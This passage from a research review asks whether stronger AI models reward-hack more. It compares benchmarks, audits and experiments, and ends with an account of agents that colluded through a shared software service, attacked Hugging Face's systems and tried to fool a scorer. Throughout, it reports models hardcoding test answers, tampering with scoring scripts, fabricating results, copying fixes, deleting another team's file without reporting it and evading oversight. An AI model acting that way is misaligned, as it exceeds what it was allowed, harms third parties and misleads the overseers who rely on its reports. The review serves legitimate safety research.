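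The simulator, which was fitted to the smaller model, predicted the larger model's typical takeover step with an average error of 11%, compared with 24% when five actual runs of the larger model were used to predict the others. It should have failed if the larger model responded to rewards very differently. So in this size range, size seems to affect hacking mainly by changing how often a model solves and hacks each problem at the start. But both models are small and faced the same known loopholes, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model large enough to find exploits that a smaller one never tries.

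## Do the strongest models cheat less often?

Comparing released models can show how often the strongest ones cheat in practice, but it can't isolate the effect of ability. The published results conflict, partly because the studies use different tasks and definitions of cheating.

### Evidence for less cheating

Gabor and colleagues tested ten models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to GPT-5.5, on the 154 *EVILGENIE* problems, using the same agent software for each. GPT-5 judged the final programs, and the hack rate is the share of attempts it classed as hacks. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems had lower hack rates, and newer models hacked less than older ones. GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts and none of Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic found a similar fall, from 14% to 1%, in its own tests on other coding problems.

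Across all ten models, however, there was no significant trend over time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked unusually often on ordinary problems, but GPT-5 and o4-mini hacked more than it did on the ambiguous ones, whose tests reject some valid answers. The models also ran at different reasoning efforts, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the newest, at medium and OpenAI's other reasoning models at high. Each agent had only ten minutes per problem, and Gabor and colleagues suggest that some may have run out of time before realising they couldn't solve it.

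Zhao and colleagues also reported less hacking by stronger models. They ran eight models on *SpecBench*, about 2,000 times in total. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, had smaller average gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. But every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is roughly the share of hidden tests that a model's programs failed. Stronger models write programs that fail fewer tests, so their gaps would be smaller even if no model cheated.

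Zhao and colleagues also sorted the programs by what had gone wrong and found that deliberate exploits were rare. The main difference between weaker and stronger models was that the weaker ones wrote more programs whose features didn't work together. The compiler that looked up its answers in a table came from OpenAI's Codex, running a frontier model. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program managing the run selected the lookup table instead because it passed 97% of the visible tests, though it passed none of the hidden ones.

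The largest differences between models appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

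| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The small differences between models at the top of the table mean little. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the differences between the top and bottom are far too large to be noise.

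Newer models generally cheated less than older ones from the same developer. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the cheating rates of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, released within a day of each other in November 2026, differ by a factor of ten. Leaving another team's file alone also takes more restraint than skill. If most of the scenarios in Gray Swan's test are like this one, the test measures a model's disposition more than the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty.

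The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, got a less favourable result for an earlier model in the same series, GPT-6 Astra. It ran simulated cybersecurity tests with the model's protective filters switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

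### Evidence for more cheating

In his audit for Cursor, Jain concluded that newer, more sophisticated models cheat far more than older ones. He had each model try to fix the same real software bugs again in a sealed environment, with the projects' history removed and almost all internet access blocked, and measured how far its pass rate fell.

On SWE-bench Pro, one of the two benchmarks he used, Claude Opus 4.6 scored less than one percentage point lower in the sealed environment. Opus 4.8 dropped 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, dropped 20.7. GPT models generally dropped less, and their drops did not grow in the same way with newer versions. On the other benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.4 dropped 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 dropped 3.4 at the same reasoning effort.

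A fall in the pass rate measures how much a model gained from looking up fixes, not how often it looked them up. A model that looked up every fix would lose nothing in the sealed environment if it could have solved the same bugs anyway. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55% of all tasks, but its pass rate fell by only 14 points when it could no longer do so. If its other results stayed much the same, it solved on its own about three-quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix. Opus therefore looked up many fixes that it could have worked out, which inability doesn't easily explain.

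Models also sometimes hacked more at higher reasoning effort. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points at the maximum effort setting and 3.8 to 5.2 points at the three lowest, which fits the access explanation. Jain adds that the size of the losses depends on the prompt, and that models tried to hack more often when told to work without stopping.

The other main evidence for more cheating concerns a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, before its release, the non-profit METR tested it on more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model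 exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR is unlikely to have overstated the problem, because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its account.

METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. This range doesn't show how often the model cheated. The longest tasks take people about a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is extrapolated far beyond them, and reclassifying a fairly small number of runs can change it greatly.

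METR's results suggest that cheating by OpenAI models fell between o3 and GPT-5 and then rose again with GPT-5.6 Sol. Roth and colleagues cite METR's finding that o3 hacked in 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Gabor and colleagues cite a later METR finding that GPT-5 hacked in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) on RE-Bench and a second set of tasks. The different task sets probably account for part of that fall.

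GPT-5.6 Sol can be among the most honest models or the least, depending on the test. When Roth and colleagues put an unguarded folder of solutions in their command-line tasks, it opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs, compared with 44.9% for GLM-5.2 and 47.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On other tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate ranged from at most 2% on the *EVILGENIE* problems to 86% on Ozer and Nti's impossible exercises.

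### No clear trend across many models

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The rules limit which systems the model may attack. A monitoring model read the record of each run and flagged attempts to go outside those limits, whether or not they worked. The measure is the share of runs with at least one flagged attempt, which is a lower bound because the monitor misses some attempts.

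Every model tried to cheat in some runs. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes much of the variation to differences in training. The measure includes failed attempts, so a stronger model doesn't score worse simply because more of its hacks work, as it can on tests that count only successful hacks.

Hack rates also didn't rise or fall consistently with model strength in the text games by Roth and colleagues. They tested 12 models on 21 games, including two-player games in which an agent could read or change its opponent's prompt. Each model played five runs of three games in every setting. Gemma 4 31B was the weakest player, winning 39.6% of the games in which it didn't hack, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strongest, winning 58.3%. Their hack rates were nearly the same, at 9.0% and 9.5%.

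Across all 12 models, the correlation between honest win rate and hack rate is 0.33, so stronger models hacked slightly more. Without Gemma, the correlation drops to 0.08. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction, but these results don't support the idea that stronger models hack less.

Gemma and Sonnet hacked at similar rates, but Sonnet, the stronger model, may have cheated on purpose more often. Nearly all of both models' hacks involved the planted bugs, which each model used in nine of 25 runs (36%). Neither model read or changed an opponent's prompt. Sonnet rarely opened a solution file, and Gemma never did. A weak player can trigger some of the planted bugs by mistake, for example by losing track of the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, so many of Gemma's hacks may have been accidents.

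### Cheating at the edge of ability

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, studied which tasks lead models to cheat. He selected 20 tasks from a private collection based on three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Nine models tried each task three times. They could read files but not edit them, and had no network access or record of later changes to the code. Because the models could not find the official fix in this environment, Gui counted their attempts to find it. These included commands that looked for later versions of the code, searched the version-control system's internal storage, or scanned the rest of the disk for a newer copy.

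For each task, Gui also measured how much the reward varied between repeated attempts. A task that a model always solves or always fails shows little variation, so high variation means the task is at the edge of the model's ability. More models tended to try cheating on the tasks with more variation. There were only two tasks on which no model tried to cheat, and both were among the least variable. One was to correct an email address in a copyright notice, and the other was to add a file type to a description of an image format.

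The finding fits the gap hypothesis, but it has limits. Gui reports how many models tried to cheat on a task, not what share of their attempts involved cheating. Variation is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. If the reward is pass or fail, variation peaks when *p* is 50% and falls as *p* approaches 0% or 100%, so a task with little variation may be nearly impossible rather than easy. Some commands that Gui counts, such as listing the installed libraries, can be part of ordinary programming. He acknowledges this for one task, where an agent could hardly fix a build failure without checking the installed packages.

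Apart from a package search on that task, Claude Opus 4.8 made no attempts. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that earlier reports described. But Opus 4.8 copied fixes from the public web in 57% of runs in Jain's audit. The blocked network in Gui's experiment doesn't explain the difference, because other models still tried to download the fix and Gui counted those attempts. The two experiments used different agent software, instructions and tasks, and Gui's agents only had to analyse the code and propose a solution. A low rate in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave honestly in another.

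### When the benchmark stays the same

The second prediction of the gap hypothesis is about a fixed set of tasks, so the decline in hacking that Gabor and colleagues found among Anthropic's models supports the hypothesis. The newer models may still be just as willing to cheat, because the hacking may only have moved to harder tasks, as Gabor and colleagues warn.

An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an older model hacks in 2% of attempts at tasks it usually solves honestly and in 20% of attempts at tasks it usually fails. The older model usually fails 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, while a newer model usually fails only 10.

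| Model and benchmark | Hack rate on tasks it usually solves | Hack rate on tasks it usually fails | Tasks it usually fails | Overall hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2% | 20% | 60 | 12.8% |
| Newer model, same disposition | 2% | 20% | 10 | 3.8% |
| Newer model, twice as ready to hack | 4% | 40% | 10 | 7.6% |
| The same model on a harder benchmark | 4% | 40% | 60 | 25.6% |

In the third row, the newer model is twice as likely as the older one to hack at any given difficulty, but its overall hacking rate is much lower. The last row shows what would happen if users gave the newer model harder work, as people tend to do with a more capable model.

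Gabor and colleagues tested coding agents in their developers' own software. On the 145 unambiguous problems, Claude Code hardcoded answers three times and Codex once. But Codex solved 77% of the problems honestly, and Claude Code only 42%. Of the problems each agent failed to solve honestly, Claude Code hardcoded answers to 3 of 84 (3.6%) and Codex to 1 of 33 (3.0%). The difference in ability could therefore explain nearly all of the difference in hardcoding, although four cases are too few to be sure.

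The same calculation gives a very different result for heuristic solutions, the partial methods that work on many test cases without solving the problem. Claude Code wrote 30 of these for its 84 unsolved problems, Codex wrote one for its 33, and Gemini CLI wrote none for its 54. Differences in ability can't explain this contrast, because the calculation includes only problems that each agent failed to solve.

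On some of the ambiguous problems, the test accepts only one arbitrary choice among many valid answers, so a better programmer is hardly more likely to pass honestly. The hack rate of Anthropic's reasoning models also fell with ability on the ambiguous problems. This suggests that the decline comes partly from a change in disposition, not just from greater ability to solve the problems. However, there were only nine ambiguous problems, and a strong model might guess the rule behind some of the expected answers.

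Gray Swan's results are, in principle, open to the same doubt. A low rate on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra would behave on work that it usually fails. Jain's results are harder to explain this way, because the newer Claude models faced a smaller gap than Opus 4.6 on the same bugs but gained more from looking up the fixes.

### Comparing models at the same honest success rate

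To separate disposition from ability, researchers would have to compare models' hack rates at matched *p*. They could first run every model several times on each task with the exploit removed, to measure its honest success rate. They would then group each model's tasks by that rate, for example into those it solves less than a quarter of the time, a quarter to half of the time, and so on. Finally, they would restore the exploit and compare the models' hack rates within each group.

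If the models hacked equally often within each group, the gap would explain why their overall rates differ. If stronger models hacked less even within the groups, they would also be less inclined to hack. Each group would contain different tasks for different models, because a problem that a strong model solves half the time may be impossible for a weak one. The exploit therefore has to be equally easy to find and use in every task. Roth and colleagues come close to this with the folder of solutions they add to their command-line tasks, since a script creates it in the same form for all 89.

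The cost would be modest. Reliably distinguishing a 10% hack rate from a 20% one takes about 200 runs per model in each group. Roth and colleagues spent about $2,500 on 2,225 runs. At that price, five models and four groups would cost about $4,500, plus another $5,000 to measure *p* with ten runs per task. The main difficulty would be finding enough suitable tasks, because repeated runs of one task provide less information than runs of different ones.

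No one appears to have published a comparison of how often released models cheat when their honest success rates are matched. *ImpossibleBench* matches those rates only at *p* = 0, where no model can solve the tasks honestly and passing takes skill at hacking as well as willingness to cheat. Thaman designed his benchmark to measure whether models exploit shortcuts when an honest solution is available, but he gave all the models the same tasks without matching their success rates.

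Two of the studies do allow a rough version, because some of their models had similar average success rates on the same tasks. In the text games, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 Plus, GPT-5-Codex and Grok 4.1 Fast won between 50.7% and 52.6% of the games in which they didn't hack. GPT-5.4 hacked in 8.5% of runs, Qwen in 22.7%, GPT-5-Codex in 23.3% and Grok in 28.5%. If a model hacks mainly in games it would have lost, its win rate in the remaining games is somewhat inflated. The models that hacked most may therefore be slightly weaker than GPT-5.4, but this seems unlikely to explain a threefold difference in hacking.

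Jain's sealed environment avoids this problem by measuring what each model can do without looking up the fix. The table gives each model's results on SWE-bench Multilingual at the effort setting where its sealed score was closest to 75%.

| Model and effort setting | Sealed score | Open score | Gain from access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 75.2% | 76.1% | 0.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium | 75.7% | 77.3% | 1.6 points |
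| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 74.4% | 79.5% | 5.2 points |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 75.2% | 79.0% | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.5, high | 74.7% | 77.3% | 2.6 points |

When compared at almost the same honest success rate, each newer Claude model gained more from access to the fixes than the one before it, while GPT-5.5 gained slightly less than GPT-5.4. The benchmark has 300 tasks, so one point is only three tasks, and the smaller differences may be noise. But Opus 4.8 gained at least 3.8 points at every effort setting, while Opus 4.6 gained less than one point at both settings Jain reports.

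These comparisons match models only on their average solve rates. A model that always solves three-quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same average as one that solves every task three-quarters of the time, but it has more tasks it can't solve and might cheat on. The gain from access also excludes fixes that a model looked up but could have found by itself. Even so, both sets of results count against the third prediction, that models with the same *p* hack at the same rate. They also show no consistent tendency for newer models to cheat less when honest ability is about equal.

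## Why do equally capable models cheat at such different rates?

Two models of nearly equal ability can differ more in how often they hack than a single model does between easy and hard tasks. On the standard tasks of Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 88.5% of attempts and o3 in 87.9%, but Opus never hacked, while o3 hacked in 11.8% of its attempts. Across all 13 models, success and hack rates had a correlation of 0.26, so the more successful models hacked slightly more, if anything.

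These success rates include tasks that a model passed by hacking, so they may overstate o3's ability. If o3 would have failed every task on which it hacked, its success rate without hacking would be 76.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate is also 76.1%, but it hacked in only 0.8% of attempts.

Even on the hard variants, GPT-4o hacked in only 4.1% of its attempts, about a third of o3's rate on the standard ones. In an analysis of variance on Thaman's 26 rates (13 models at two levels of difficulty), the model accounts for about 83% of the variation and difficulty for 14%. Those shares depend on which models and tasks Thaman chose, and a wider range of difficulty would increase difficulty's share.

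### Two DeepSeek models

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same 671-billion-parameter architecture and the same pretraining. DeepSeek post-trained V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning, whereas R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. V3 hacked in 0.6% of attempts (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The difference was similar in all four task families, ranging from 0.4% versus 12.1% in data processing to 0.7% versus 15.8% in speeding up programs.

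Ability doesn't explain the difference in cheating rates. R1-Zero succeeded slightly more often than V3. Some of R1-Zero's successes may have come from hacks, but even on the hard variants, V3's hack rate rose only to 3.9%.

The two models also cheated in different ways. V3 mostly read answers from leaked metadata, while R1-Zero mostly forged intermediate results or tampered with the scoring. In one data-processing task, R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions and found that the script never loads the trained model. R1-Zero then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file.

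R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning but without the supervised fine-tuning that V3 received. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to hack, or supervised fine-tuning may have taught V3 not to, and this comparison can't separate these explanations. Thaman therefore describes the result as an association with a whole post-training pipeline.

Other companies' models show the same ordering. OpenAI's GPT-4o hacked at a rate of 0.9%, while its four reasoning models hacked at rates between 6.8% and 11.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro hacked more than Gemini 2.5 Flash (4.6% against 0.8%), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.9% against 0%). In each case, Thaman considers the models that hacked more to be closer to pure reasoning training.

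The Google and Anthropic pairs are weaker evidence than the other two. Thaman lists only the four OpenAI reasoning models and R1-Zero as trained mainly by reinforcement learning, and places Claude 3.7 Sonnet somewhere in between. The Claude comparison is also between an older model and a newer one, so anything Anthropic changed in the meantime could have caused the fall to zero.

### Before and after reasoning training

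In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the developer had trained the second model from the first. They built eight settings where a model can score well by doing something its user wouldn't want. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, an agent has to summarise an article, but the file is empty and the scoring script checks only the format of the answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that script and made up a summary.

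In all four pairs, the model exploited such flaws more often after reinforcement learning. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170%. OLMo 3, whose starting version had already been trained on the written reasoning of two other reasoning models, had the smallest increase. DeepSeek's R1 exploited flaws 56% more often than V3.

The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The models had trained largely on mathematics and code, so they may have learned specific habits that carried over to similar tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic, which attributes Claude Sonnet 3.7's special-casing of tests partly to training that rewarded it. On this view, reinforcement learning increases hacking largely by rewarding hacks, so the effect should depend on how many flaws the training tasks contain.

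Greater ability may explain some of the increase. Before reinforcement learning, some models made too little progress in the article setting to reach the point where they could cheat. In several settings, honest work can never earn the full score, because the quota can't be met or one of the tests is wrong. Getting better at honest work therefore doesn't reduce a model's reason to hack, and the study can't show whether reasoning training would also increase hacking on tasks the model learns to solve.

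Longer reasoning affected cheating rates less than training did. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at two levels of reasoning effort. All six exploited flaws more often at the higher level, but the error bars overlap for three of them. Each also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploitation. Both Claude models' exploitation rates were highest, or tied for highest, with reasoning switched off.

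Reinforcement learning can also make a model give more weight to what a grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues describe an example from the o3 training run discussed earlier. A user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model explicitly disregarded the user's request. They picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour was.

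Even identical training affects models differently. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on their number game, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The hack rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had risen from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B reached only 17%, although it had hacked almost constantly in the game. The researchers suggest that specialised pretraining on code makes a model more likely to exploit tests.

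### Telling models not to cheat

If a sentence in the prompt changes how often a model cheats, a difference in ability can't explain the change. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 problems from Cybench, a collection of problems from old hacking contests, in which the agent has to find a hidden string. The agents could search the web, where people have published solutions. The study counted every search for a solution, and every attempt to read the answer from the agent's own test environment, as an attempt to cheat, even if it failed.

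Models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks when they had no instruction about cheating. An instruction to solve the problem legitimately reduced this to 18.6%, and a longer warning that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure reduced it to 8.5%. The average share of problems that models solved honestly rose from 26.1% to 36.0% with the plain instruction and to 34.4% with the warning.

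The table gives the number of tasks, out of 23, on which some of the models tried to cheat.

| Model | No instruction | Plain instruction | Warning of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 | no valid run | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Claude Opus 4.8 cheated most when it had no instruction, but not because the problems were too hard for it. Under the plain instruction, it solved 20 of the 23 problems honestly, which must include at least 12 of the 15 on which it had tried to cheat without an instruction. GPT-5.5 solved 17 honestly under the plain instruction and had tried to cheat on only five without one.

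The prompt without an instruction did not forbid web searches, so a model could reasonably have treated a published solution as fair help. Part of the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may therefore come from what each assumes is allowed when the prompt doesn't say. An explicit rule removed nearly all of that difference. Models knowingly broke a rule less often, but in seven runs under the warning, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

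In a shorter article on the same experiment, Kouremetis (2026) reported that the instructions backfired in four models. The full paper treats these increases in cheating as noise. Each model attempted each task once per prompt, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two identical runs can differ by about four tasks. Gemini 3 Flash's increase from 7 to 16 tasks is larger than that, but it coincided with unusually long sessions and is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

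The instructions did change how models cheated. Models searched the web for the solution on 25 tasks, down from 161, but tried to read the answer from the test environment on 20, up from 15.

In three of their text games, Roth and colleagues gave five models either the rules alone, the rules with an instruction to follow them, or an explicit ban on hacking. Hack rates fell at each step, though not to zero. In the same games, they separately varied the stakes by simply asking the model to win, promising reward and punishment, or telling it that it would be replaced if it lost. Raising the stakes had little effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less under the greater threats.

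Kouremetis and colleagues threatened to fail a model for cheating, which reduces the incentive to hack, while Roth and colleagues threatened to penalise it for losing, which increases that incentive. The models hardly responded to the second threat, though both should have mattered if models responded consistently to incentives. An explicit statement of what is allowed seems to influence them more than the stakes do.

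Models also differ in which cues affect them. Ozer and Nti added a cue suggesting a guardian, criminologists' term for someone whose presence discourages an offence. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate fell from 97% to 75%, but the rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed.

### The case of o3

Asking older models not to cheat did not always work. In June 2025, METR reported that o3 hacked in almost every run of one RE-Bench task, in which the agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model while producing nearly the same final weights. The agent can score well by copying the reference weights instead of training. METR tried several changes to the prompt, but they did little to stop the hacking.

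*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* describes a small replication in which o3 hacked in all ten runs. Telling o3 that it had to train its own model and couldn't copy the reference made no difference. Warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to three in ten.

Asking a model not to cheat can have very different effects on different tasks. In *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, o3 had access to the files that run a chess game and played against an engine it had no realistic chance of beating. Adding "Please don't cheat" cut its hack rate from 72% to 12%. On a simplified version of METR's task, where o3 hacked in 98% of runs, the same words had almost no effect. Perhaps o3 recognised editing a chess position as cheating but saw copying weights as a clever way to save time.

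The chess game also allows a comparison between models on a task beyond all of them, since none could win honestly. With the basic prompt, o1-preview hacked in 16% of games, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 never hacked.

### After the first hack

How likely a model is to hack can change during a single conversation. In the ten-game Wordle runs described earlier, a model that had hacked once nearly always hacked again, a pattern Roth and colleagues call "addictive".

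But a model that has found the solution file can open it again. Runs with an early hack also come disproportionately from the models most prone to hacking, so later hacks would be more common in those runs even if the first hack had no influence on them.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports an experiment that gets around both problems. Some agents first worked on a problem whose record showed an accepted cheat, and others on a problem with an empty record. Every agent then received a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen the cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on having the earlier conversation in context.

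The agents in both groups were equally capable, so an example of successful cheating more than doubled the cheating rate without changing the gap between ability and task difficulty. Long agentic tasks may therefore magnify small differences between models, because a model that hacks a little more readily on the first subtask can see its own hack as an example while it works on the rest.

### Different models, different exploits

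A single hack rate can hide large differences in how a model cheats. In the text games, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's prompt in 60% of runs but opened the solution file in only 10%. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the file in 56% of runs and never edited an opponent's prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the planted bugs in only 8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 12 models, but edited its opponent's prompt in 31%. No other model edited its opponent's prompt in more than 6% of runs.

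Thaman's results are much more consistent. R1-Zero hacked most in all four families of tasks, followed each time by o3 and o4-mini. Those families share a layout and offer similar exploits, while the exploits in the text games range from using a file left in a folder to interfering with another player. A model's tendency to cheat seems to carry over between similar exploits, but much less between different ones. To predict how a model will behave, a developer would need to test it on the kind of exploit it will meet in use.

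### Do difficulty and disposition add or multiply?

If harder tasks raised every model's hack rate by the same number of percentage points, the differences between models would stay the same. If harder tasks multiplied every rate by the same factor, the differences would grow. Comparing hack rates on Thaman's standard and hard variants can test both possibilities.

| Model | Increase from standard to hard | Hard rate divided by standard rate |
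|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 points | undefined (from zero) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 points | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 points | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.3 points | 2.1 |
| o1 | 5.6 points | 1.8 |
| o3 | 7.8 points | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 8.4 points | 1.6 |

Neither rule fits, because the models that already hacked often had the largest increases in percentage points but the smallest in relative terms. Whether o3 or GPT-4o looks more sensitive to difficulty therefore depends on which of these measures is used. A straight line describes all 13 models fairly well, with the hard rate equal to about 1.5 times the standard rate plus 2.4 percentage points.

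A threshold could explain this pattern. Suppose a model's tendency to hack varies from run to run along a bell curve, and a run contains a hack whenever that tendency exceeds a threshold. Post-training sets where the model's curve lies, and difficulty shifts it towards the threshold. The same shift adds many more hacking runs if the curve starts near the threshold, but it multiplies the hacking rate by more if the curve starts far away.

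The change from standard to hard tasks corresponds to a similar shift for each of the seven models that hacked most, between 0.32 and 0.39 standard deviations, but to a larger shift of between 0.61 and 0.75 for the four models with low but non-zero rates. A shift of 0.35 would have raised GPT-4o's rate from 0.9% to 2.2%, but Thaman observed 4.1%. Each low rate is based on only a few hacks, so the larger shifts may be partly due to chance. The extra decoy files in the hard variants may also contribute.

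Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues describe something similar inside Qwen, where the signal for work going badly usually rose before a hack, but no fixed level triggered one. They compare this to students taking an exam, who are more likely to cheat when it is going badly but differ in how likely they were to cheat to begin with.

Under a threshold account, greater difficulty raises the hacking rate by the most percentage points in models that are already fairly ready to hack, and the gaps between models widen before they narrow. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 grew from 11.8 points on the standard tasks to 18.4 on the hard ones. Tests at more levels of difficulty would show where it stops growing.

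## Do stronger models cheat more cleverly?

A hack rate counts every hacked attempt once, whether the model copied an answer from an open file or spent days breaking into another company's servers. Stronger models could therefore cheat more cleverly without cheating more often. Rogero concludes that hacks have become more sophisticated as models have improved, while the evidence on how often models hack is mixed.

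"Cleverly" can mean several things that researchers could measure separately: how many steps an exploit takes and how hard they are, whether the model has to find the exploit itself, and whether its account of its work matches what it did. An exploit can rank high on one measure and low on another. In Thaman's log task, o3 found the answers itself but needed only two commands to copy them. The lookup-table "compiler" from *SpecBench* was 2,900 lines long, but the agent didn't have to discover the exploit because it could already see the tests.

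### Longer exploits that nobody planted

In a 2025 benchmark, models had to make real open-source software run faster without breaking it. On one task, o3 made the test load a copy of the software other than the one it was supposed to improve, then attached its own fast version of the function that the test measured. To do this, o3 had to carry out several steps in the right order and know well how the programming language starts up.

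The most sophisticated hack that the benchmark's developers saw did not come from the newest model. In their other published examples, GPT-5 replaced a calculation with a table of stored answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked three numbers in a list instead of all of them. Most hacks were crude. About 18% of attempts passed the correctness tests with a hack, but only 1–5% also reached the required speed.

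In March 2026, Anthropic reported a hack by Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. According to Rogero, the model sometimes worked out which benchmark the questions came from, then looked for its answers online and decoded them. Anthropic documented 18 attempts, two of which succeeded.

The most elaborate known case happened in July 2026, when agents running OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

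METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the incident from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, though they did not intend this. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task.

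OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but the agents found that they shared a service for installing software and used it as a message board. Within hours, they had a way to work out the hidden string for any task without breaking into the target. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents kept going because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the string in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. But OpenAI had not set up such a check, so, as METR points out, the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the strings they already had.

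The length of the attack is a poor measure of how hard it was to cheat, because the agents performed many difficult steps they didn't need. METR found no sign that the agents had discovered a general way to fool the scorer by the end of its study period on 13 July. The number of steps in the simplest working exploit would be a better measure.

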